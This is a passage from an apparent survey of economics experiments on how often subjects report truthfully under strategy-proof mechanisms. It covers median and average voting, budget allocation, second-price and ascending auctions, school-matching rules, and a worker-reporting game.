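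Another 70 of this person's reports were 10. Reporting 10 lowers the sender's payoff only if the partner also reports exactly 10, and it spares the partner a payment. Against a partner playing a dominant strategy, reports of 8, 9 and 10 all earn the sender 150 points, but they give the partner 170, 180 and 190 respectively. Some subjects may have chosen 10 out of generosity, since the table showed them both payoffs. But the popularity of 8 suggests otherwise, because that report gives the partner the least of the three.

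Homma and colleagues also tested a *voluntary contribution mechanism* with the same values and cost. Each person offers a contribution, and the project goes ahead if the offers cover the cost. Otherwise everyone gets their money back. Truth has no special role, and no strategy is dominant. In 96 of the 99 Nash equilibria, the project is not built. Yet 78% of pairs chose the same equilibrium, with contributions of 8 and 12, which gave each person 170 points, 10 more than without the project. Under the pivotal mechanism, the person with value 9 ended up with 150 points when both played dominant strategies, 10 fewer than without the project.

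People can therefore settle on a good equilibrium even when there are many others, including many bad ones. Subjects could see in the table that contributions of 8 and 12 covered the cost exactly and split the gain equally. The pivotal table gave subjects no such reason to choose one of the two dominant strategies over the other, or over the many reports that usually paid the same.

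## Median and average voting

The Groves mechanism has only one equilibrium, in which everyone tells the truth. Average voting also has only one equilibrium outcome, but almost everyone has to misreport to reach it. Under median voting, telling the truth is a dominant strategy, but there are many equilibria. Experiments with average and median voting show what people do when lying earns them more than telling the truth and when it earns them the same.

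### Three voters and two rules

Suppose three people must choose a number from 0 to 100, such as the percentage of a club's budget to spend on equipment. Their peaks are 20, 40 and 90.

Under the *median rule*, the outcome is the middle vote, which is 40 if everyone votes truthfully. The person with peak 20 could then only raise the outcome and the person with peak 90 could only lower it, so either would move it further from their own peak. Voting truthfully is a dominant strategy, but there are other equilibria. If all three vote 70, the outcome is 70, and nobody can change it alone. It is also an equilibrium for all three to vote 100, although everyone would prefer 90.

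Under the *average rule*, the outcome is 50 if everyone votes truthfully. The person with peak 40 could lower it to 40 by voting 10. The other two also have reasons to exaggerate, and the only Nash equilibrium is votes of 0, 20 and 100, which average 40.

| Rule | Votes | Outcome | True votes | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 20, 40, 90 | 40 | three | yes |
| Median | 0, 40, 100 | 40 | one | yes |
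| Median | 70, 70, 70 | 70 | none | yes |
| Average | 20, 40, 90 | 50 | three | no |
| Average | 0, 20, 100 | 40 | none | yes |
| Average | 10, 10, 100 | 40 | none | no |

### Finding the equilibrium of the average rule

With three voters, a person's best vote under the average rule is three times their peak minus the sum of the other two votes, or the nearest end of the scale if that number falls outside it. If the other two vote 0 and 100, the person with peak 40 should vote 120 − 100 = 20. The person with peak 90 then faces votes of 0 and 20 and would need to vote 250 to bring the average to 90, so they vote 100. The person with peak 20 faces votes of 20 and 100 and would need to vote −60, so they vote 0.

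Renault and Trannoy (2005), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that the equilibrium outcome is unique, even if some votes count more than others. This is because in equilibrium everyone whose peak is above the outcome votes 100, and everyone whose peak is below it votes 0. Suppose there were two equilibria, with outcomes of 40 and 60. Anyone who votes above 0 in the second has a peak of at least 60, so they vote 100 in the first. The average vote in the first would then be at least 60, which contradicts its outcome of 40.

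Renault and Trannoy also give a formula for the outcome. With n equally weighted voters, it is the median of the n peaks and the n − 1 points that divide the scale into n equal parts. In the example these points are 33.3 and 66.7, and the median of 20, 33.3, 40, 66.7 and 90 is 40. In equilibrium, the person above 40 votes 100, the person below votes 0, and the person at 40 votes 20, which makes the average 40.

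The median and average rules agree here because the middle peak lies between 33.3 and 66.7. If that peak were 30 instead of 40, two people would vote for 0 and one for 100, so the average rule would give 33.3.

Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, point out that the formula has the same form as Moulin's strategy-proof rules, which take the median of the peaks and some fixed ballots. An organiser could therefore ask for peaks, add fixed ballots at 33.3 and 66.7, and get the average rule's equilibrium outcome from truthful votes. Renault and Trannoy also note that in an equilibrium of the average rule, no group of voters can change their votes together and all gain. Under the median rule, by contrast, if everyone votes 70, the voters with peaks 20 and 40 would both gain by switching to their true peaks together.

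The 2011 paper is theoretical, and its main result is a limit on how far strategic voting can move the outcome from the average peak. In a large electorate with an average peak of 50, the equilibrium outcome lies between about 29 and 71, while the median peak could be almost anywhere on the scale. Renault and Trannoy also mention some field evidence from France. Firms there may divide their training tax among several schools, which amounts to average voting on how to spend the money. Small firms in particular usually give it all to one school, as the equilibrium predicts.

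### Experiments with a single number

Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, tested whether people choosing the quantity of a public good under the average rule vote for their assigned peak. Renault and Trannoy describe only moderate misreporting in the experiment, with outcomes between the truthful one and the equilibrium, while Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, cite it as evidence that people vote strategically when the best vote is easy to find.

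*A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues, 2018) gives rates for both the median and average rules. At the University of Milano-Bicocca, 84 students played 25 rounds under each rule, in groups of 21. Each student in a group had a different peak from 0 to 20 and chose a number on the same scale. In the average rule's equilibrium, students with peaks below 10 vote 0, those with peaks above 10 vote 20, and the student with a peak at 10 votes 10.

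Under the average rule, students cast the equilibrium vote 44.4% of the time and the true vote 8.9% of the time, excluding peaks of 0, 10 and 20, where the two votes coincide. The incentive to exaggerate was tiny. A student with peak 5 who voted 5 instead of 0 moved the average by a quarter of a point, worth less than four cents even if the experimenters picked that round for payment. Students needed experience to find the extreme vote. Only about a quarter of votes were extreme in the first five rounds, when students did not learn the results, and the rate rose once they did.

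Under the median rule, 19.6% of votes were true. This is about four times the rate expected from random votes, but it is low for a dominant strategy, and it did not rise with practice. Some false votes leave a student no worse off under the median rule, so students could not learn from the results to avoid them. In the phases where students kept the same peak for five rounds, between 48% and 61% of votes were false but on the same side of the previous outcome as the student's peak. For example, if the last median was 10, a student with a peak of 5 could vote 0, 3 or 8 and expect to be no worse off than with a true vote.

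The group outcomes are much less informative than the individual votes. Under the average rule, outcomes converged towards 10, which De Sinopoli and colleagues present as evidence of strategic voting. But the peaks are symmetric around 10, so truthful votes would also average 10, and random votes would usually come close.

### Dropping the highest and lowest votes

Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) show in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* that dropping the most extreme votes before averaging, as some sports do with judges' scores, does not remove the incentive to exaggerate. They look for equilibria from which no group can profitably deviate, which excludes cases like three votes of 70. In these equilibria, everyone except possibly one person votes at an end of the scale, as long as at least three votes remain after trimming.

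They give an example with peaks of 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85. Under the plain average, the equilibrium votes are 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, which give 40. Dropping one 0 and one 100 leaves 0, 0 and 100, which average 33.3. The median rule gives 25. Trimming therefore moves the equilibrium outcome towards the middle peak, which can be far from the centre of the scale.

Louis and colleagues tested the three rules with 135 students at the University of Cyprus, 45 for each rule, in groups of five for about 80 rounds. Students knew everyone's peaks and saw one another's votes change live until time ran out. Louis and colleagues measured how far votes were from the peaks instead of counting truthful votes. The table shows the average distances on a scale from 1 to 100.

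| Rule | Middle voter | Voters next to the middle | Outermost voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 17.0 | 22.5 | 18.7 |
| Average without highest and lowest | 14.3 | 23.6 | 16.8 |
| Median | 2.8 | 10.4 | 18.6 |

Under the median rule, the middle voter voted almost truthfully, while the outermost voters misreported as much as under the plain average. Their votes rarely affected the median, so almost any vote on their side of it was a best response. Group outcomes under the median rule were still only 2.3 points from the target on average. Under the plain average and the trimmed average, they were 4.6 and 6.3 points from equilibrium, respectively, and further from the outcome truthful votes would have produced. The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), adds that trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the payoff of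 the worst-off voter.

### Why a budget with three projects is harder

When a group divides a budget between two projects, choosing one amount fixes the other. With three projects, the group can take the median vote for each, but the medians may not add up to the budget. The *normalised median rule* scales them up or down in proportion until they do. Because of this scaling, truthful voting is no longer a dominant strategy, as Puppe and Rollmann show with an example in which five voters divide 100 units.

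| Voter | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| 4 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| After scaling by 100/80 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 |

Voter 1 wants 60 units for project C, and the rule would give it 75. If voter 1 misreports 35, 35 and 30, the medians become 10, 10 and 30. These add up to 50, so the rule doubles them to 20, 20 and 60, which is what voter 1 wants. Under the ordinary median rule, a voter who misreports can only push the median away from their peak. Here voter 1 uses a low vote for project C to increase the scaling factor, which raises the shares of the other two projects.

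If voter 1 tells this lie, the other four can do no better than vote truthfully, so the votes form an equilibrium. Puppe and Rollmann also prove that when one voter's peak is the median for all three projects, it is an equilibrium for everyone to vote truthfully. In that case, the medians add up to the budget without scaling.

Under the average rule, voters again have reason to exaggerate. In one equilibrium for the peaks in the table, voter 4 puts all 100 units on project A, voter 2 puts them all on B, and the other three put them all on C. The average is 20 units for A, 20 for B and 60 for C, the same division as in the median equilibrium.

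### Puppe and Rollmann's experiment

In October 2015, Puppe and Rollmann had 120 subjects, mainly students, vote in fixed groups of five at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Twelve groups used the average rule and twelve the normalised median. Each group faced three of four possible sets of peaks. For each set, the group voted five times when subjects knew only their own peak, and later three times when they knew all five peaks. This produced 288 group outcomes and 1,440 individual votes under each rule.

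Subjects earned between about 14 cents and €2 per vote, depending on the total distance between their peak and the outcome. Payoffs fell steeply near the peak, from €2 for an outcome exactly at the peak to 64 cents for one ten units away. In the example above, the lie would raise voter 1's payoff from 32 cents to €2.

For each set of peaks and each rule, Puppe and Rollmann picked one *focal* equilibrium, the simplest for subjects to find. In this equilibrium, at least four people put the whole budget on one project under the average rule, and at least four vote truthfully under the normalised median. Puppe and Rollmann chose the peaks so that both rules had the same focal outcome.

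| | Average | Normalised median |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with the outcome of truthful voting | 0% | 13.5% |
| Groups with the focal equilibrium outcome | 2.8% | 13.5% |
| Groups with an efficient outcome | 69.8% | 76.7% |
| True votes | 6.2% | 19.0% |
| Votes that fit the focal equilibrium | 35.8% | 17.0% |

Individuals cast equilibrium votes twice as often under the average rule as under the normalised median, but groups reached the equilibrium outcome about five times as often under the normalised median. Every vote affects the outcome under the average rule, so a single deviation usually prevents the group from reaching equilibrium. If the five votes were independent, all five would fit the equilibrium only 0.6% of the time under this rule (0.358⁵). Under the normalised median, a vote can be far from the equilibrium vote without changing any of the three medians.

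A group can also reach the equilibrium outcome with votes that are not an equilibrium. In the three-person example, votes of 10, 10 and 100 average 40, but the person with peak 20 could gain by voting 0. In two of the four sets of peaks used in the experiment, one voter needed to tell a particular kind of lie to play the focal equilibrium. Under the normalised median, nobody in that position told that lie, but two groups still reached the equilibrium outcome.

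Most groups missed the exact equilibrium, but they did not reach an outcome that was bad for everyone. When subjects knew all the peaks, 89% of outcomes under the normalised median were efficient, compared with 65% under the average rule. Average payoffs were also higher under the normalised median, at 39 cents per vote compared with 33. The steep payoffs favour a rule that often gives one person exactly what they want. The total distance between the outcome and the peaks was also smaller under the normalised median, but that difference was only just statistically significant.

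Under the average rule, subjects quickly learned not to vote truthfully. When they knew only their own peak, truthful voting fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth, excluding the one position in which the truth was the equilibrium vote. From the second round on, 47% of votes were best responses to the others' votes in the previous round. Subjects could work out the best response from that round's outcome and their own vote.

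### Who told the truth

Puppe and Rollmann call one voter in each set of peaks *pivotal*. In two of the sets, this voter's peak is the median for every project, and the truth is their only best response if the others vote truthfully. In the other two sets, the pivotal voter can get their exact peak by lying, as voter 1 can in the example. For the other four voters in each set, the truth is a best response to truthful votes, but many lies are equally good.

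Puppe and Rollmann publish a single truthful-report rate for all pivotal voters, but their totals for truthful and equilibrium votes let us separate those who should tell the truth from those who should lie. In the table, a best response means the best vote if the other four voters are truthful.

| Voter | True votes, others' peaks hidden | Best responses, others' peaks hidden | True votes, all peaks known | Best responses, all peaks known |
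|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal, should tell the truth | 24% | 24% | 67% | 67% |
| Pivotal, should lie | 21% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Not pivotal | 15% | 67% | 19% | 74% |
| All | 16% | 56% | 24% | 66% |

When subjects knew all the peaks, pivotal voters, who could get their own peak by telling the truth, told it two thirds of the time. Non-pivotal voters told the truth less than a fifth of the time, though about three quarters of their votes were best responses. This suggests that many subjects understood when their vote mattered and told the truth mainly when it did. Groups always voted with hidden peaks first, so experience could explain some of the difference between the two conditions, but it cannot explain why pivotal and non-pivotal voters behaved so differently in the same rounds.

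None of the pivotal voters who could have gained by lying found the lie that would have worked. They voted closer to their peaks on average than non-pivotal voters did, and Puppe and Rollmann think pivotal voters understood that their vote mattered. The lie is hard to find, because someone who wants 60 units for a project has to see that voting for only 30 will get them 60. Losing strategy-proofness therefore did little harm in practice.

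False votes from the other four voters sometimes moved the group away from the truthful outcome. In the two sets of peaks where truthful voting is an equilibrium, the pivotal voter told the truth in 58 of 144 votes, but groups reached the truthful outcome only 37 times. So in at least 21 cases, the others' false votes changed the outcome even though the pivotal voter was truthful. A voter can vote well above their peak on one project without affecting its median, but they must take the extra units from another project, where their vote may cross the median.

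### What harmless lies mean for partial honesty

Some economists remove bad equilibria from their models by assuming *partial honesty*, meaning that people tell the truth whenever lying gains them nothing. This assumption has a strong effect under the ordinary median rule, where telling the truth is always a best response. If all three voters in the opening example are partially honest, they cannot all vote 70 in equilibrium, because each could tell the truth without changing the result, and the only remaining equilibrium is truthful voting. Under the average rule, the assumption changes nothing because each person has only one best response to the others' votes.

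Puppe and Rollmann conclude that their results do not support partial honesty. The clearest evidence comes from non-pivotal voters who knew all the peaks. They cast 320 votes that were best responses to truthful voting, but only 82 of these (26%) were truthful, even though a truthful vote would have earned the same payoff in every case. Puppe and Rollmann report that Block's 2014 doctoral thesis found the same pattern in votes on a single number, where many non-pivotal voters chose a false best response over the true one.

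Doubts about the others' reports give a person a monetary reason to tell the truth, as under the uniform rule, which makes the false votes harder to explain. Subjects had good reason for doubt, because most votes were false. Puppe and Rollmann note that voting truthfully would be optimal for someone who considered all peaks equally likely for the others.

Some subjects may have believed that lying could benefit them in later rounds. The groups stayed together for several rounds with the same peaks, and some subjects said afterwards that they had tried to irritate the others with false votes while the peaks were hidden. Partial honesty would not rule out such tactical lies. This explanation is weaker for votes cast once everyone knew the peaks, because a false vote could no longer hide what a person wanted. The instructions also asked subjects for a vote, not for their peak, so even people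 who dislike explicit lies may not have felt that they were lying.

These results do not rule out the weaker assumption that some people are partially honest. With all peaks known, a group of five cast 1.2 true votes on average, though the averages do not show whether the same people kept telling the truth. Whether one partially honest person is enough to guarantee the median peak depends on who it is. If only the person with peak 20 is partially honest in the opening example, votes of 20, 30 and 30 are an equilibrium with an outcome of 30. If only the person with peak 40 is partially honest, every equilibrium gives 40, because at any other outcome one of the other two could gain by changing their vote to bring it back to 40.

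## Truthful reports in auctions and matching

In an auction, people report what an object is worth to them. In a matching mechanism, they rank schools, jobs or objects. Both settings have strategy-proof rules, and experimenters can assign values and rankings just as they assign peaks. Subjects in sealed-bid auctions are truthful about as rarely as the Texas students were under the uniform rule, and most of their false bids do not reduce their earnings. Truthful rankings are more common, though the rates depend heavily on what experimenters count as truthful.

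### The second-price auction

In a *second-price auction*, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an object is worth $40 to a bidder. The table shows what the bidder would earn from three possible bids.

| Highest rival bid | Bid $30 | Bid $40 (true) | Bid $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| $35 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| $45 | $0 | $0 | −$5 |
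| $55 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The bid determines whether the bidder wins, but the rivals' bids determine the price. A bidder who values the object at $40 and bids less may lose it when the price would have been below $40, and one who bids more may win it at a price above $40. Bidding exactly $40 avoids both mistakes, so it is a dominant strategy.

The economist William Vickrey, who analysed this auction in 1961, pointed out that it is equivalent to an ascending auction. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains, and that bidder wins at the current price. A bidder who plans to quit at $40 wins in the same cases, and at the same price, as one who submits a sealed bid of $40.

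### How far bids are from values

Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, found that subjects do not treat ascending and second-price auctions as equivalent. Prices in ascending auctions soon matched the theory, but prices in second-price auctions stayed higher than predicted. Li reports that the price equalled the second-highest value in 76% of the ascending auctions and at most 20% of the second-price ones, although subjects played 30 rounds. The price in each auction depends on one bidder, so these figures are not rates of truthful reporting.

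Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, reported how often individual bids equaled the bidder's value, counting bids within five cents as equal. The bidders were students at the University of Houston, and the object's value to each of them was a random amount between $0 and $28.30. Kagel and Levin also ran first-price auctions, in which the winner pays their own bid and bidders should bid below their value, and third-price auctions, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid and bidders should bid above their value.

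| Rule | Bidders | Below value | At value | Above value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 5 | 92.1% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| Second-price | 5 | 5.7% | 27.0% | 67.2% |
| Second-price | 10 | 9.6% | 32.5% | 57.9% |
| Third-price | 5 | 4.2% | 6.1% | 89.8% |

The students responded to the pricing rule, bidding their value about four times as often when doing so was a dominant strategy as when it was not. Most bids in the second-price auctions were still above the bidder's value.

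Overbidding usually lost bidders no money, because it does so only when they win at a price above their value. With five bidders, this happened to about 5% of bids. Another 5.7% of bids were too low. Even if all of those bidders had missed a profitable purchase, at least 89% of bids would still have been best responses, ignoring differences of a few cents. But if all five bid at random over the range of values, 73% of their bids would also be best responses, because most of the five lose however the group bids.

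Fewer auctions were in equilibrium, because a single costly bid prevents it. The winner lost money in a quarter of the five-person auctions, so at most 75% of them were in equilibrium. Allowing for the low bids, at least 46% were.

Kagel and Levin think overbidding persists because subjects do not naturally ask what they gain by winning with a higher bid, and because experience rarely corrects them. Three out of four winners made no loss, which could lead subjects to believe that bidding higher raises their chance of winning without much effect on the price. Only two of 21 subjects bid exactly their value in at least the last five rounds of a series.

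Subjects typically bid about a dollar above their value, whether that value was high or low. If everyone adds the same amount, the object still goes to the person who values it most, but the price is too high. *Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions*, a reanalysis of Kagel and Levin's data, found that overbidding remained just as frequent over time, but the object went to high-value bidders more reliably as the amounts by which people overbid became more alike.

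In some earlier experiments, subjects reportedly learned to bid their value. Kagel and Levin point out that those experiments did not allow bids above value. The restriction itself could therefore produce truthful bids, because subjects who wanted to overbid could bid no more than their value.

### Why ascending auctions work better

The 1987 comparison involved only two groups of bidders in each format. Li ran a larger comparison at Ohio State University in 2015, with 18 groups of four per format. In the first five rounds, the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value was $8.04 with sealed bids and $3.19 in the ascending auction. In the next five rounds, the gaps were $4.99 and $1.77. These errors are large, since the winner would have earned only about $4 if everyone had bid truthfully.

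Li attributes the difference to obvious strategy-proofness, which the ascending auction has and the sealed-bid auction lacks. But subjects in the ascending auction also watch the price rise and see how many rivals remain. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, in *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, use these two auctions as their leading example of people missing a dominant strategy. In an experiment published in 2022, they separated the effects of these differences by adding three auction formats to Li's two.

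| Format | When subjects bid | Price clock | Number of rivals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | in advance | none | hidden |
| Sealed with clock | in advance | shown afterwards | hidden |
| Sealed with clock and rivals | in advance | shown afterwards | shown |
| Live without rivals | as the price rises | shown | hidden |
| Live with rivals | as the price rises | shown | shown |

Only the live formats are obviously strategy-proof, but after the first three rounds, live bidding accounted for only 12% of the improvement from the sealed format to the full ascending auction, and its effect was not statistically significant. Showing the clock accounted for about half of the improvement, and showing the number of rivals accounted for almost 40%. By the end, about 40% of bids in the ordinary sealed auction were more than €1 above value, compared with under 20% in each of the other formats.

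Subjects who submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock therefore learned nearly as well as those who bid live. Live bidding helped in the first round, when average errors were €6 to €10, compared with €12 to €15 in the sealed formats. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch suspect that it helped because live auctions are more familiar. The advantage was absent in a less familiar variant with a random surcharge, although subjects had already played ten ordinary auctions by then. The first round matters a great deal for decisions that people make only once, such as choosing a school.

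Earlier work had shown that changing the expected loss from overbidding strongly affects bids in sealed second-price auctions. McGee and Levin (2019) found a much smaller effect in ascending auctions. People who recognise a dominant strategy have no reason to care how much they would lose by playing another, so this result supports Li's view that dominance is easier to see in an ascending auction. It does not show whether live bidding or the clock is responsible.

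A clock also changes the odds that bidders face when they decide. In a sealed auction, raising a bid from $40 to $41 matters only if the highest rival bid falls between the two, which is unlikely. In an ascending auction, a bidder faces the same choice only once the price has reached $40. By then few rivals may remain, and the chance of winning at a loss is much higher. Even a bidder who does not recognise the dominant strategy has a stronger reason to stop.

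### Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles

Deferred acceptance assigns students to schools in three steps:

1. Each student applies to the first school on their list. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
2. Each rejected student applies to the next school on their list. Schools compare new applicants with those they already hold, and again keep the ones with the highest priority.
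3. When there are no more rejections, the provisional places become final.

A student rejected by a popular school can still displace someone at their second-choice school, so ranking the popular school first doesn't reduce their chance of getting into the second.

In top trading cycles, each person points to the owner of their favourite object, and people who form a closed loop trade and leave. Those who remain then point to the owner of their favourite remaining object, and this repeats until everyone has left. The procedure can also assign objects that nobody owns at the start. In *Strategy-Proofness of Stochastic Assignment Mechanisms*, Schmelzer (2018) had everyone rank the objects before a computer gave each person a random one to start with.

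Truthful ranking is safe here because people who want an owner's object keep pointing to that owner as long as the owner remains. The owner can therefore try for a better object first without losing a trade that was already possible.

In *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets*, Guillen and Veszteg (2019) tested both rules and also collected rates of truthful reporting from Chen and Sönmez (2006), Pais and Pintér (2008), Calsamiglia and colleagues (2010), and Pais and colleagues (2011). The table gives a range for experiments with several treatments.

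| Experiment | Deferred acceptance | Top trading cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Sönmez | 56–72% | 43–50% |
| Pais and Pintér | 67–82% | 87–96% |
| Calsamiglia and colleagues | 57–58% | 62–74% |
| Pais and colleagues | 58–76% | 62–84% |
| Guillen and Veszteg | 68% | 46% |

Deferred acceptance produced more truthful lists in two of these experiments, and top trading cycles generally produced more in the other three, so neither rule is clearly better at getting people to report truthfully.

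Some people misreport their preferences even after taking part in a real matching system. Li describes an experiment in which Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) recruited medical students who had recently gone through the US residency match. The match's organizers advise applicants to rank jobs in the order they prefer them, and for practical purposes this is their best strategy. Yet 23% of the students submitted false lists when they faced the same algorithm in the experiment. In a separate survey, 17% of applicants said they had submitted a false list in the real match.

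Field data also show some applicants making unmistakable errors. In Hungary and Israel, some ranked a degree programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one.

### False lists that lead to the same school

*Boston versus deferred acceptance in an interim setting* (Featherstone and Niederle, 2016) shows how a group can be in equilibrium even though several members submit false preference lists. Five Stanford students competed for two seats at a school called Gold here, one at Silver and one at Bronze. All five preferred Gold to Silver and Silver to Bronze. Three were "Top" students, who had priority over the two "Average" students at every school, and lotteries broke the remaining ties.

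Under deferred acceptance, the Top students always take the seats at Gold and Silver if they rank those schools first and second. The Average students can get only Bronze, so any list that includes Bronze is a best response for them. In the last five rounds, 92% of Top students' lists and 63% of Average students' lists were truthful, which is 80 out of 100 lists overall. If students had told the truth independently at these rates, all five would have done so in about 30% of rounds.

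But every Top student ranked Gold first and Silver second, and at least 37 of the 40 lists from Average students included Bronze, so at least 17 of the 20 rounds were in equilibrium. The two groups also faced very different tasks. Students could leave schools off their lists, so 15 lists were possible. Only two were right for a Top student, compared with 11 for an Average student.

### How the definition changes the rate

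An experimenter can count a report as truthful when the whole list matches the participant's true preferences, when the first choice does, or when the list leads to the same outcome as the true list would. The definition affects both the observed rate of truthful reports and the rate expected from random reports.

| Experiment | What counts as correct | Observed | Chance share |
|---|---|---|---|
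| Kagel and Levin, five bidders | bid within five cents of value | 27.0% | 0.4% |
| Guillen and Veszteg, deferred acceptance | whole list | 68.0% | 4.2% |
| | same school as with a true list | 72.0% | 50% |
| Guillen and Veszteg, top trading cycles | whole list | 46.4% | 4.2% |
| | same school as with a true list | 53.6% | 50% |
| Schmelzer, choosing from menus | all four choices | 78.1% | 4.2% |
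| | the one choice that affects the outcome | 95.3% | 52.1% |

In Guillen and Veszteg's experiment, each subject ranked four schools and competed against three computers. The computers' preferences made the result depend only on which of two schools the subject ranked higher. Half of the 24 possible lists put those two schools in the right order. Under top trading cycles, subjects wrote the true list 11 times as often as random choice would, but they got the school they preferred of the two barely more often than random choice would. Their most common mistake was to move the school where they had priority from second place to first, and subjects who did this lost their favourite school.

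Schmelzer found the same problem in an experiment with students in Berlin, using a rule in which people take turns picking objects, in a random order. Subjects chose their favourite from menus of four, three, two and one object before learning their place in the order. Only one of these choices affected the outcome, and 95.3% of subjects got it right, but only 78.1% got all four right.

When other subjects submitted a complete ranking under the same rule, 86.1% ranked all the objects truthfully. Menus therefore appear to produce more truthful behavior than rankings when subjects are judged on one choice, but not when they are judged on all four. A single choice is also much easier to get right by luck, because the person who goes last has only one object to choose from.

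The rate of truthful reporting also depends on whether whole lists or only first choices are counted. In a second part of Featherstone and Niederle's experiment, students had independent random preferences over four schools. Under deferred acceptance, 66% of lists were completely true, and at least 71.7% had the true favourite at the top. Among random lists, 1.6% would be completely true, since students could again leave schools out, and 25% would have the true favourite at the top.

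Raw percentages from these experiments therefore cannot be ranked. A 27% rate of bidding within five cents of one's value is not obviously worse than a 68% rate of listing four schools truthfully. Subtracting the share of truthful reports expected by chance makes the rates easier to compare, but does not adjust for differences in payoffs, practice or the difficulty of the rule.

### Truth as the default answer

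A subject who does not understand a matching rule may just copy the assigned ranking. To see how often this happens, Guillen and Veszteg created reversed versions of deferred acceptance and top trading cycles. These read each submitted list from the bottom up, so the dominant strategy is to submit one's true ranking in reverse order.

Only 16% of subjects did this under reversed deferred acceptance, and 26% did under reversed top trading cycles. Another 31% and 22%, respectively, submitted their true ranking, even though it was no longer optimal. These truth-telling rates are nearly half those under the ordinary rules, so Guillen and Veszteg conclude that about half of ordinary truth-telling is naive.

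That estimate assumes that people report the truth by default equally often under both versions. Some subjects might understand the ordinary rule but be confused by the reversed one, although subjects solved practice problems about as often under both. The practice problems give another reason to doubt that truthful subjects understood the rules. Under ordinary top trading cycles, 46% of subjects submitted their true ranking, but fewer than 4% had correctly worked out an example assignment beforehand.

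Featherstone and Niederle's results also suggest that dominance explains only part of truth-telling. When preferences were random, truthful ranking was an equilibrium under the Boston mechanism but not a dominant strategy. Subjects still ranked truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 66% under deferred acceptance. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only seven Boston sessions and four deferred-acceptance sessions, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

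### Explaining the rules differently

Standard instructions describe the steps of the algorithm and leave participants to work out why reporting truthfully is optimal. In *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler*, Katuščák and Kittsteiner instead tell participants that they will get the object they ranked highest among those that other participants' reports leave available to them. In their experiment with top trading cycles, this description increased truthful reporting. The effect was larger for subjects who were better with numbers, so a clearer description may not do much for the people who struggle most.

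Advice can also raise truth-telling without improving understanding. Guillen and Veszteg cite matching experiments in which most participants were easily swayed by advice, whether right or wrong. Researchers could separate understanding from obedience by giving people the new description of both an ordinary rule and a reversed one. Someone who understood the descriptions would submit their true ranking under the ordinary rule and reverse it under the other.

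## When subjects prefer an equilibrium built on false reports

People who overbid in an auction or misrank schools gain nothing by it and sometimes lose. A false report can also help someone else. In *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, Brown, Park and Velez (2026) study a game in which two workers both do at least as well when everyone claims to be skilled as when everyone is honest, so low truth-telling in this game need not be a mistake.

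### Two workers and one employer

Each worker is a beginner or an expert, and only the worker knows which. The employer asks both of them, then assigns salaries and two tasks, one delicate and one routine:

- If both report "expert", each gets a high salary and half of each task.
- If both report "beginner", each gets a low salary and half of each task.
- If the reports differ, the reported expert gets a high salary and the whole delicate task. The reported beginner gets a low salary and the whole routine task.

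The next table shows what a worker earned in the experiment, counting both salary and the burden of the work.

| Worker's true type | Own report | Partner reports "beginner" | Partner reports "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | beginner (true) | $2 | $4 |
| Beginner | expert | $2 | $4 |
| Expert | beginner | $1 | $0 |
| Expert | expert (true) | $2 | $4 |

Experts always earn more by telling the truth. Beginners earn the same either way, because the higher salary for reporting "expert" exactly makes up for the harder work, so both reports are dominant strategies for them. The rule is therefore strategy-proof. It is also bossy, because a beginner who reports "expert" raises the partner's pay from $2 to $4 (unless the partner is an expert who claims to be a beginner) without changing their own.

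A third subject, called the staffer, stands in for the employer and makes no decisions. The staffer earns $5 if the reports identify both workers correctly, $3 if they identify one, and $1 if they identify neither.

| True types | Reports | Workers' payoffs | Staffer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| two beginners | both true | $2, $2 | $5 |
| two beginners | both "expert" | $4, $4 | $1 |
| beginner, expert | both true | $4, $2 | $5 |
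| beginner, expert | both "expert" | $4, $4 | $3 |
| two experts | both "expert" (true) | $4, $4 | $5 |

If everyone reports "expert", no worker earns less than under honest reporting, and some earn twice as much. Brown, Park and Velez call this the worker-optimal equilibrium. The three players' total earnings are the same as when everyone reports honestly, so each beginner's lie moves $2 from the staffer to the other worker.

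### Why a cleverer mechanism does not help

A result in Repullo (1985), *Implementation in Dominant Strategies under Complete and Incomplete Information*, shows that the employer can't get rid of this equilibrium by asking different questions if the mechanism has to work whatever the workers believe about each other.

Such a mechanism needs an *ex post equilibrium*, a plan that specifies each type of worker's message and that nobody would want to depart from even after learning the other's type. Repullo's result, as Brown, Park and Velez restate it, is that every ex post equilibrium of the direct-revelation mechanism has a counterpart in any other mechanism that reaches the same target in an ex post equilibrium. The counterpart produces the same outcomes, including the unwanted ones.

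To prove this, suppose the employer designs a mechanism in which experts send message X, beginners send message Y, and every combination of types leads to the intended assignments. Now suppose beginners also send X.

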